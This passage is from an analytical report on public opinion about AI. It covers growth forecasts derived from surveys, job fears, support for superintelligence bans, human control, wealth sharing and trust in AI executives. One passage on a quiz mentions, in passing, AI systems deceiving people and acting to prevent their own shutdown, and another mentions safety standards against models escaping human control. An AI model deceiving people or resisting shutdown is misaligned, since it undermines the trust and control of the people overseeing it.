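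The study can't show that this would happen, because it compared different people at one point in time. People who are anxious about AI in general may give high answers to both questions, so changing one answer might not change the other. To find out, researchers would have to persuade some respondents that AI will improve quickly and see whether they then expected more unemployment.

Pew's experts were less worried about jobs than the public, whereas Anthropic's staff were more worried. This could be because Pew surveyed a broader group of experts, asked whether there would be fewer jobs in 20 years, and did so two years earlier, when AI was much weaker. Either way, insiders do not share a single view of AI's effect on work that the public could learn from them.

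### From survey answers to growth forecasts

Sacher and colleagues also calculated the economic growth that each person's answers implied. They used the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In nursing, for example, AI may chart patients' vital signs on its own, help nurses plan care and be useless for bathing patients. It may also create new tasks, such as checking a care plan it proposed.

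The model calculates output, wages and unemployment from five kinds of answers: which tasks AI can do, how much people use it for them, how much of that work it does alone, how much time it saves, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. The public's median answers imply that the US economy will be growing by 5.4% a year in 2030, while those of Anthropic's staff imply 17.1%. At 17.1%, an economy doubles in less than four and a half years. The US economy grew by 2.2% last year.

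A simpler calculation shows why the forecasts differ so much. Suppose AI cuts the time for any task it can do to a quarter, and an accountant works 40 hours a week. If AI can do 28% of her work, the public's average answer, she saves about 8 hours. If it can do 75%, the staff's average, she saves more than 22. If AI only halves the time, she saves about 6 hours using the public's answer and 15 using the staff's. The share of work AI can do is multiplied by the time it saves on that work, so a group that gives higher answers to both gets a much higher forecast. Park reports that beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied growth.

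The model calculated the 5.4% from people's answers about tasks and time, so it is not a growth forecast by the typical American. It also leaves out many people, since only half of the public sample, roughly 5,500 people, got questions about 2030, and only 3,259 of them answered everything the model needed. Those who skipped questions had less settled views or less patience, and may well have expected less of AI.

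The model behind the calculation also excludes recessions, political opposition, advances in robotics and the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs (Brown, 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*). Someone who thinks AI could do half of all office work but expects Congress to prevent it may therefore get the same forecast as someone who expects a smooth boom. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed the model questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others considered its most extreme scenario a thought experiment, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

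The answers of Anthropic's staff come close to that extreme scenario, in which annual growth reaches 15% and unemployment nearly 12%. The economy in 2030 is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Because 45% of the larger economy is about as much as 60% of the smaller one, workers as a group gain almost nothing. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra income, so someone could believe the forecast and still object to the outcome.

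### Would better information win people over?

In science communication research, the *deficit model* is the idea that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and that teaching them the facts would win them over. If this were true of AI, people would view it more favourably as they learned more about it, and the most experienced users would worry least about their jobs.

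The evidence on whether experience with AI makes people less worried is mixed. In YouGov's survey for Anthropic, people who used AI at work every day worried less about job loss than people who never used it, but the daily users may have been less worried to begin with. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that Claude users who reported the largest speedups worried more about AI displacing workers, as did those in jobs more exposed to AI.

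The public does not dismiss AI as hype either. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that only 21% of adults thought people were making too big a deal of AI, while 36% thought they were making too small a deal of it. She also said that in 1999, when only about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% liked having access to so much information. Yam cautions that the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people don't fear every technology they haven't tried.

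Experts lack information about the public, too. Nearly 80% of the experts Pew surveyed thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. The experts may be partly right, since people don't always notice the AI in a map or a search engine. But a developer who assumes everyone already relies on AI will probably overestimate how much it has helped them.

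### Who gains and who pays

Another explanation is that people believe AI will create wealth but expect others to receive it. In October 2026, the polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online for Axios. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that positive answers about AI's effect on economic growth outnumbered negative ones by 10 points, but negative answers led by about 30 points on job creation. Many people seem to accept the industry's claim that AI will make the country richer without expecting it to create more jobs.

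Executives' plans give the public some reason for doubt. When Just Capital asked how companies would use the profits from AI, executives favoured research and development (30%) and shareholders (28%) over training workers (17%). Investors and the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while most executives planned to spend 1% to 5%.

If people disapproved of AI mainly because they expected to lose from it, then among people who thought AI equally capable, those who expected to gain would approve of it more. Existing surveys don't make that comparison, and one finding fits the explanation poorly. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages fall by more than 10% for knowledge workers such as lawyers and programmers, but rise for electricians and others whose work AI can't do. Yet people in the richest households, many of whom do knowledge work, are more excited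 about AI than people in the poorest. Expected gains and losses could still explain this, because the rich are more likely to own shares, which would do well in that scenario, and few people of any income have studied Anthropic's model. Electricians may also doubt that their wages would rise if thousands of former programmers retrained to compete with them.

Some of the harms people fear from AI have little to do with money. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 57% of the public and 37% of experts were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people. A teacher who answered another Pew survey worried that AI was taking over children's curiosity and critical thinking, and wanted them to keep struggling with difficult things. Wiblin, who uses AI for hours every day and feels more mentally active for it, said he shared such worries but would not put them first. He and the teacher might agree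 about how AI can affect a child's homework and still disagree about how much the struggle matters, which is a difference in values that a more accurate forecast wouldn't resolve.

### Selection and pay among insiders

Insiders' expectations may also reflect who becomes an insider. Someone who thinks AI is a passing fashion is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and someone who works there has reasons to believe in its product. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion by November 2026. Employees who hold shares benefit when investors believe AI will soon do most office work.

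If selection and pay explained the gap, equally knowledgeable people outside the industry would view it less favourably. Pew found some evidence that they do. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies, so knowledge evidently isn't the only influence on experts' views. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to expect AI to be good for the country (63% compared with 36%). But female experts were still three times as likely to expect this as women in the general public, so the gap between experts and the public isn't just a result of AI research being mostly male.

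People who distrust companies may prefer to work at universities, so the difference between university and company researchers doesn't show that pay changes anyone's opinion. Following AI researchers who moved from a university to a company would be a better test, because it could show whether they became more optimistic after the move or were already more optimistic than their colleagues.

Anthropic's staff do not seem to be simply optimistic about AI. Nolan describes the company as built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and most of its staff expect unemployment to reach a level that would be a national crisis. They seem to have been drawn there by a belief that AI will be powerful, and people can believe that while also expecting it to do great harm. The belief also suits investors, because software that can replace a tenth of the workforce would be worth a lot to its seller.

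Anthropic's leaders don't agree on how soon the disruption will appear in the economy. In June, Amodei said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", while McCrory's analysis of 18 months of the company's research found no significant effect on the US labour market so far (Fortune, 2026). These statements are consistent because Amodei was talking about the future and McCrory about the present. But the staff's forecast of 12% unemployment can draw little on national employment data yet, so it rests mainly on what employees see inside Anthropic and how far they think the rest of the economy will follow.

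## Does the public want the futures on offer?

Someone who worries about AI may still want much of what AI leaders promise. She might hope for an Alzheimer's cure, dread losing her job and have no opinion about superintelligent assistants. A few pollsters have asked about the promises separately. Most Americans like the idea of cures and abundance, but they also want people to stay in control of AI and oppose building superintelligence until someone has proved it safe. Few welcome a life without paid work.

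### Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the most detailed survey on this subject. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, had the polling firm Bryson Gillette question 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), includes the descriptions that respondents read. "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals on its own and matches skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, from treating patients to managing corporate strategy, so it is close to AGI. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks, so it is the same as superintelligence. The table shows the percentage of adults who gave each answer about whether and how to develop them.

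| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never develop it | 17 | 30 |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40 | 34 |
| Ambiguous | 22 | 16 |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17 | 16 |

The institute's headline figure, that 64% oppose developing superhuman AI under current conditions, combines two different positions. The 30% who answered "never" reject the future that Altman describes, and the other 34% might accept it from a company that could prove its system safe. Outright opponents are therefore a minority, though they outnumber the 16% who would let companies go ahead now. That 16% is a fairer measure of support for the status quo than the institute's 5%, which counts only people who want AI developed "as quickly as possible". The lower figure leaves out people who are content with normal business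 processes, and they also accept roughly what companies are doing.

The 34% wanted proof that superintelligence is safe before anyone develops it, which is a stricter condition than not releasing an unsafe one. AI leaders might say they agree with these respondents, since none of them proposes to release an unsafe superintelligence. But companies do much of their safety testing on models they have already trained, and the respondents' condition, taken literally, would forbid that training.

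People who knew more about AI's current abilities, as measured by a quiz, were more cautious. Among the highest scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI only once it was proven safe, or never, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. This gap is partly a result of how the quiz was scored. Respondents gained points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so those who thought AI dangerous tended to score higher. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to AI, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

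The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the results. It announced the survey in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, alongside a public statement against superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. One of the survey's answers closely matches the safety condition, so polls by other organizations are a useful check.

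Other polls found similar opposition with different questions. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, while 17% think it would be mostly beneficial. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that when Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again in September 2026, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% figure doesn't show that opposition has fallen from 64%, because the earlier survey covered all adults and let them make their approval conditional on safety.

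Support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels chose between pairs of policies. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The standards would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Many voters evidently chose the ban because the only alternative was no regulation.

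This makes any single figure for support for a ban hard to interpret. For example, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Support for putting safety first is more consistent. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, and CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

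Most Americans expect superintelligence to arrive, even though many would prefer to delay it. Bryson Gillette found that 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI, while 23% thought governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. The Future of Life Institute found that nearly half of adults expected it within five years.

### Human control

AI leaders all say people should stay in charge, although they accuse one another of not meaning it. The public agrees with the principle. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting American workers, compared with only about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with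 China. Labow adds that Democrats and Republicans gave human control similar priority, although they disagree about the pace of AI development. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

Questions about particular decisions are more informative than asking whether humans should stay in control, which is easy to agree with and could mean anything from approving each decision to being able to switch the AI off. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide unsupervised whom to hire, who gets a loan or a college place, which prisoners to parole or which patients to treat first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% did not want AI used at all. Of the same respondents, 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day.

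These answers conflict with the reported expectation of some Anthropic employees that people will hand over authority as AI proves itself. Those employees could reply that people would change their minds if AI made fairer parole decisions than judges, and they might be right. But people may also want to be able to question the judge or vote out the official who appointed her, and more accurate decisions don't give them that ability.

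Some people already prefer AI's judgment to their government's. *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's international surveys about AI. Of 1,041 people in 64 countries, 38% agreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about how AI affects their lives, and 28% disagreed. The project, which promotes public participation in decisions about AI, recruited respondents online, and two-thirds were under 35, so they do not represent any country's population. More than half also distrusted their government, which suggests that some answers reflected a low opinion of governments more than a high opinion of AI.

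### Life without paid work

Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Few welcomed being free to pursue their own interests, and far more thought that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Young people and people who hadn't voted in 2024 liked the idea of that freedom most, but fewer than 30% of either group saw it as a good thing.

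They also preferred a government guarantee of a job to a universal basic income, which pays everyone whether or not they work. Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters favoured the jobs guarantee, while consistent Democrats were more inclined towards a basic income. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, thinks policymakers should work out how to make a jobs guarantee practical.

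In a separate survey of 6,594 people in March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked what the government should do for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Of the respondents, 54% wanted it to create new jobs, 17% wanted direct payments, and 15% wanted no intervention. The question described the jobs as "good-paying" and the payments as enough to meet "basic needs", so some people may have chosen the jobs for the higher income rather than the work.

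Blue Rose also had a political purpose. Its report ends by showing which kinds of videos about AI increase support for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the whole report as party messaging. Blue Rose's purpose is a good reason to read the report's wording closely, but pollsters who were not trying to help Democrats have found the same preference for work.

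In its eighth Global Dialogue, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to choose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. One guarantees everyone a job, with shorter hours and better conditions, while the other guarantees everyone an income, and work is no longer central to life. More people chose the jobs (52%) than the income (39%). The gap was narrowest in North America, at 47% to 41%. People in financial difficulty also preferred the jobs, but those among them who disliked their current job split about evenly.

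Participants then explained their choices and voted on one another's explanations. People who chose jobs talked about purpose, stability and social connection, and 60% of voters agreed with one person's explanation that working was part of their purpose in life. Others feared that people with nothing to do would turn to crime or drugs. Views on this argument varied by culture, with 75% of Indonesians but only 10% of Buddhists agreeing that guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption. People who chose an income wrote that they could do meaningful things without having to work to survive, and 62% agreed. The two sides differed less over whether people need something worthwhile to do than over whether an employer has to provide it.

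Only 27% of participants said their current job met their own definition of a good one, although 67% said it made a meaningful contribution to the world. Their preference for guaranteed jobs therefore does not mean they endorse the jobs they have. The society they chose had shorter hours and better conditions, so they might welcome a company's proposal to automate the dull parts of their work, but a proposal to replace the work with a monthly payment would leave out much of what they said they valued.

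Americans have similar fears about purpose. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes Elon University's May survey of 1,505 US adults. Asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI replaces people in most tasks and undermines their sense of purpose and meaning, while 36% agreed that it frees people from most routine tasks and lets them find greater purpose and meaning. Losing routine tasks is a much smaller change than losing most tasks, so someone could reasonably believe both statements.

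In a later Elon survey, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), 70% of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 81% said the same of their role in their family. Among all adults, 65% agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful.

Amodei's point that people enjoy swimming without being the best at it may reassure those who take pride in their skill. It doesn't help a father who takes pride in supporting his children, because no one depends on him to swim. A guaranteed income would feed his children, but he would no longer be the one supporting them.

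Some AI users want more time away from work. In December 2025, Anthropic had its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 11% mainly wanted time for family, friends and leisure, and another 10% wanted financial independence. But the largest group, at 19%, wanted AI to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work. A software engineer in Mexico said that with AI's help he could leave work on time to collect his children from school, which is very different from not wanting a job.

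Enthusiasm for using AI at work is also limited outside this group. In Anthropic's YouGov survey of the American public, majorities wanted no AI involvement in most of their own job tasks. Even for research and data analysis, which respondents thought AI did best, nearly half wanted none.

### Ownership

If AI did most of the work, most of the income would go to whoever owned the AI. When Blue Rose asked its 12,000 respondents who should own the robots and AI systems, the most common answer was that every citizen should own an equal share. Ramamurti reports that an even larger percentage wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters favored private ownership somewhat more than Democrats did, but they still preferred broad sharing.

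The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 59% of American adults agreed that the wealth AI generates should be widely shared, and 60% agreed that workers must adapt on their own rather than expect outside help. These views can be consistent, since a laid-off clerk might think she is responsible for retraining and still think she should own part of the technology that replaced her.

The Collective Intelligence Project asked why people thought AI's benefits should be shared. The most common reason, chosen by 46%, was that developers built AI on shared human knowledge. 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for the use of personal data. Compensation for lost jobs ranked first in the Middle East and North Africa, where 50% chose it, and led narrowly in Europe.

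The reason for paying people affects who should get the money. If AI companies owe compensation for lost jobs, a nurse who keeps her job has no claim. If they owe a return on human knowledge, she has the same claim as everyone else, including a farmer in a country without any AI companies.

People were less consistent about how to share the wealth. Asked what they would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of participants chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global fund should deliver AI wealth, 67% wanted cash sent directly to people and 9% wanted government grants or better services. The project's tentative explanation is that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Nearly half named corruption as a concern about such a fund.

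AI leaders have mostly promised everyone access to AI, such as a personal superintelligent assistant, rather than ownership of it. An accountant who lost her job to AI could use such an assistant to look for work, but her former employer and the company that sold it the software would still keep the money that used to pay her salary. OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund, which would automatically give Americans a stake in AI companies, comes closer to what the public wants. The fund would share the returns but would not necessarily give people a vote on what the companies build.

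### Cures, opportunity and Africa

AI leaders' promises about medicine are popular. Bryson Gillette found that 83% of adults considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 8% considered it a bad one. Better access to education and health care came next, at 75%. Curing disease and helping people with disabilities also ranked highest among the hopes in Anthropic's YouGov survey.

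Support falls as the promises become more ambitious. 67% of respondents approved of solving all major scientific challenges as a reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% approved of creating abundance. Only 58% approved of "ending disease, aging, and death", and 22% called it a bad reason. Expanding human capabilities and consciousness had the least support, at 53%. The 150-year lifespan Amodei describes is more ambitious than curing cancer but less ambitious than ending death, so support for those goals doesn't show how many people want it.

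People in Sub-Saharan Africa are among the most hopeful about AI. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 80% of respondents there thought AI's benefits were likely to reach their region, a higher share than in any other region. Among the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed, 24% of Sub-Saharan Africans viewed AI negatively overall, compared with about 35% of North Americans. Many of the Sub-Saharan African users saw AI as a way to start a business without the money to hire staff. An entrepreneur in Cameroon said AI took 30 seconds to find a payment platform available in the region, and that the search would otherwise have taken a month.

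Both studies missed people without reliable internet access, and Anthropic interviewed only people who had already chosen to use its product. The studies are therefore better evidence about ambitious young people in Lagos or Nairobi than about farmers in rural Niger. Respondents' hopes were also fairly modest. Those in the Global Dialogue expected business tools, health care and education to reach them, and people can want all of these without wanting companies to build superintelligence.

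### A typical vision, part by part

Suppose a company combined the most common promises into one vision, in which AI cures most diseases, makes goods abundant and eventually ends ageing. The company builds superintelligence as fast as it judges safe, and the technology does nearly all paid work. Governments pay people an income, and everyone gets a superintelligent assistant. Private companies own the AI, but humans stay in control. The table marks each part as wanted, opposed or unasked, based on the surveys above.

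| Part of the vision | Public view | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cures for most diseases | Wanted | 83% call this a good reason to develop expert-level AI |
| Abundance | Wanted | 66% call this a good reason to develop superhuman AI |
| An end to ageing and death | Wanted, less strongly | 58% call it a good reason and 22% a bad one |
| Humans stay in control | Wanted | About 80% call it extremely or very important |
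| Superintelligence when the company judges it safe | Opposed | 64% want it never or only once proven safe and controllable |
| AI does nearly all paid work | Opposed | Under 30%, even of the young, welcome the freedom |
| An income instead of a job | Opposed | 54% want the government to create jobs, 17% to pay people directly |
| Private companies own the AI | Opposed, less clearly | Equal ownership by citizens is the most common choice |
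| A superintelligent assistant for everyone | Unasked | Claude users want help managing their lives, but from today's AI |
| Automated AI research | Unasked | Bryson Gillette asked only about AI that improves itself without permission |
| The whole vision, with its costs | Unasked | No survey made people choose between, say, faster cures and secure jobs |

The parts of these futures that people want are mostly results, such as cures and abundance, while the parts they oppose are mostly the means of getting those results or changes that would come with them. Many people hold both views. Since 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 57% wanted such AI either never developed or developed only once proven safe, at least 40% must have given both answers.

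Whether the public can have the cures without the AI it opposes depends on how capable the AI must be. Amodei's forecast of rapid cures assumes AI more capable than the expert-level kind that most respondents already wanted to hold back. If the cures do require such AI, the public will have to accept it or wait longer for them. But if specialized programs that can design drugs but can't run a company would do nearly as well, the public could have most of the cures without AGI.

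A useful poll would describe this choice and ask people how many years they would wait for a cancer treatment in return for better proof that AI was safe. Answers would probably vary with age and health, since a ten-year delay matters more to a patient than to a healthy student. Many people both want cures and oppose superintelligence, so until someone asks them to weigh the two, AI leaders can cite their demand for cures and critics can cite their opposition to superintelligence.

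## How far does the public trust the people who run AI companies?

Pollsters who measure "trust in AI" may ask about AI systems, the companies that make them, particular executives, or whether those executives should make decisions for everyone else. A woman who asks ChatGPT about a rash, for example, may trust its answer, know nothing about OpenAI as a company and still not want Sam Altman to decide what happens to her job. Most Americans are sceptical on all four counts, and they give some of their lowest ratings when asked who should make those decisions.

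### AI systems and the companies that make them

In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, while 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. When the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults a similar question in May, 36% did not trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). But people's trust in AI depends partly on how accurate they think it is, so these polls are weak evidence of what they think of its makers.

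Questions about companies get similar answers. In Pew's February survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues report the same figure for 2024, but the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Gallup asks about businesses in general, including, for example, banks that use AI to screen loan applications. In 2026, 27% of adults trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

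Polls about particular brands are more favorable, though many people have no opinion of them. Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing". In March and April 2026, 32% of adults trusted OpenAI at least somewhat, 23% did not, and 44% had no opinion. For Anthropic, the figures were 17%, 9% and 73%. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026), based on a March survey of 2,187 registered voters, found that 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of Elon Musk's company xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of a company the researchers had made up, so few people were claiming to recognize names they did not know.

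People say they trust most of the companies they know, so a brand that more people trust than distrust can still compare badly with other brands. Morning Consult calculates the share of people aware of a brand who distrust it, then averages the results by industry. Of 198 industries, AI had the tenth-highest distrust, slightly above social media and below tobacco, dating apps and cryptocurrency.

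Distrust of AI brands is strongest in rich English-speaking countries. Net trust in ChatGPT (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) is 18 in the United States, 21st of the 28 countries in Laughlin's report. It is 80 in Nigeria, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five people in Britain say they are not fans of the AI giants.

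### Named executives

The harshest ratings of individual leaders come from a survey that the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published in August 2026. They asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35%. Altman had 31%, Mark Zuckerberg 29%, Google's Sundar Pichai 26% and Dario Amodei 24%. Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, came last with 19%.

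The published shares of respondents who trust and don't trust each executive add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say that they had never heard of him. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) therefore goes too far in taking the results as evidence that young people deeply loathe these men. The polling firm Verasight did offer that answer when it surveyed 2,000 adults of all ages in April. It published the results in *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI.

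The table shows percentages from both surveys. The last column is the favourable share among people who had a favourable or unfavourable view.

| Executive | Trust (CNBC, ages 18–34) | Favourable (Verasight, all adults) | Unfavourable | Neither | Not familiar | Favourable, of those with a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | 31 | 18 | 28 | 24 | 31 | 39 |
| Elon Musk | 30 | 34 | 47 | 16 | 2 | 42 |
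| Jensen Huang | 26–29 | 18 | 12 | 25 | 45 | 60 |
| Dario Amodei | 24 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 50 | 48 |

Altman ranks above Amodei on trust in the CNBC poll, but people who have a view of both men's conduct seem to like Amodei better. The CNBC ranking therefore partly reflects how well known each man is. Young adults who have never heard of Amodei will probably answer "don't trust" even if they don't think badly of him. The two surveys differ in other ways that could matter. Young adults are warier of AI than most, Amodei was in the news more by August, and someone can like an executive without trusting him with AI. But half of adults did not know who Amodei was in April, so it seems unlikely that three-quarters of young adults had formed a low opinion of him by August.

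### Leaders as decision-makers

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some, and 3% had a lot. This is the best single measure of public trust in AI leaders because it covers all adults and asks about the leaders as a group, so it does not depend on whether people recognize a name.

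Morning Consult's results suggest that many people lack trust in AI leaders without necessarily believing they are dishonest. The pollster asked people which of a list of statements about AI companies they agreed with. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement.

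The questions about decisions are the most relevant to the futures AI leaders describe, since those futures would affect everyone. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters don't trust AI leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. In Anthropic's YouGov survey, 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% for both the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. The result is more credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it.

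Morning Consult found the opposite order for companies and government. When it asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. The two pollsters asked different questions, and people may think AI companies know how to use their own product without wanting them to decide how a whole country uses it. They also scored the answers differently. Anthropic counted only the people who trust each institution, while Morning Consult subtracted the people who distrust it, so the same opinions could produce both rankings. For example, if 15% of people trusted AI companies and 29% distrusted them, while 20% trusted the government and 48% distrusted it, the government would lead by 5 points under Anthropic's method and trail by 14 under Morning Consult's.

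Most young adults want someone other than AI companies to set rules for AI, even though few trust the federal government. In the CNBC survey, 40% of young adults wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% wanted an independent expert body to do it, and 8% wanted no regulation. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* found that only 19% of Americans under 30 trust the federal government to do the right thing most or all of the time.

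### What people would tell AI leaders

Most polls measure how much people distrust AI leaders, but not why. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI program to interview 1,184 American adults. The program began by asking what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. It asked up to 12 questions and adapted each one to the previous answers. Software then sorted the conversations into 13 themes and scored the feeling behind each from 0 to 10.

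About a third of the people interviewed (32%) talked about the companies' motives and honesty, with an average score of 3.3. They often mentioned profit. One woman in her late twenties or early thirties wanted companies to have no part in writing the rules because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits." Others objected to secrecy. A man of about 40 wanted companies to explain clearly how their AI works, what data it uses and how it reaches decisions, and another man wanted to see why an AI had given him a particular answer. People also wanted companies to be open about what AI can't do. Power also came up. A woman over 55, who said she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, did not want people like Musk and Altman "determining how my government should act".

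These complaints are mostly about the position AI leaders hold. The woman who objected to profit would object to Altman's successor for the same reason, even if the successor were more likeable. A regulator that did not earn money from AI might satisfy her.

The interviews are better evidence of what participants meant than of how common their views are. YouGov says the participants are not nationally representative, and people who most dislike AI probably declined to be interviewed by an AI. The opening question also suggested that participants talk about their experiences of using AI, which may be why 63% discussed its everyday uses, mostly with approval. Morning Consult's nationally representative survey found similar complaints. In it, 33% said AI companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns, 31% said they put profit before the public good, and only 13% said they are upfront about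 their products' limits and risks.

### Other executives and politicians

Americans seem to judge Altman much as they judge other technology billionaires. In a June 2025 poll published by Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter rules on large technology companies, 50% of respondents disapproved of Altman. More disapproved of Amazon's Jeff Bezos (67%) and Zuckerberg (74%), but more people had an opinion of them. Among respondents with an opinion, 78% disapproved of Altman, 76% of Pichai, 75% of Bezos and 59% of Apple's Tim Cook.

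The percentages in that poll are doubtful. In another poll seven months later, Tech Oversight (2026) found that only 49% had an unfavourable opinion of Zuckerberg, and a quarter of the country is unlikely to have changed its mind about him in that time. The differences between executives within one poll are more reliable, since everyone answered the same question.

The ratings of AI leaders and politicians come from different pollsters, but both asked about Musk, so his ratings offer a check on whether the results are comparable. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of adults viewed Musk favourably and 58% unfavourably. Of those with a view, 40% were favourable, close to Verasight's 42%. On the same measure, Vice President JD Vance scored 42% and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War, scored 39%, the same as Altman. Amodei and Huang scored higher than either politician.

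Altman is therefore about as popular as Hegseth, a divisive member of the cabinet. Unlike Hegseth, he doesn't serve in a government that voters can remove. The public doesn't think much better of elected leaders' work on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how Donald Trump handles the issue and that few think either party has the advantage on it.

### Why people distrust AI leaders

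People may have learned from social media to suspect technology companies in general, but that doesn't explain which AI companies they distrust most. Many commentators trace the distrust to social media, and The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) attributes a growing backlash against technology companies partly to a $17 billion settlement by Meta. If people were punishing AI companies for what social networks did, they would distrust Meta's AI much more than OpenAI's. But Morning Consult found that, of the people with an opinion, 44% distrust Meta AI and 42% distrust OpenAI, which became famous for a chatbot. Only 28% distrust Google's Gemini, even though Google owns YouTube.

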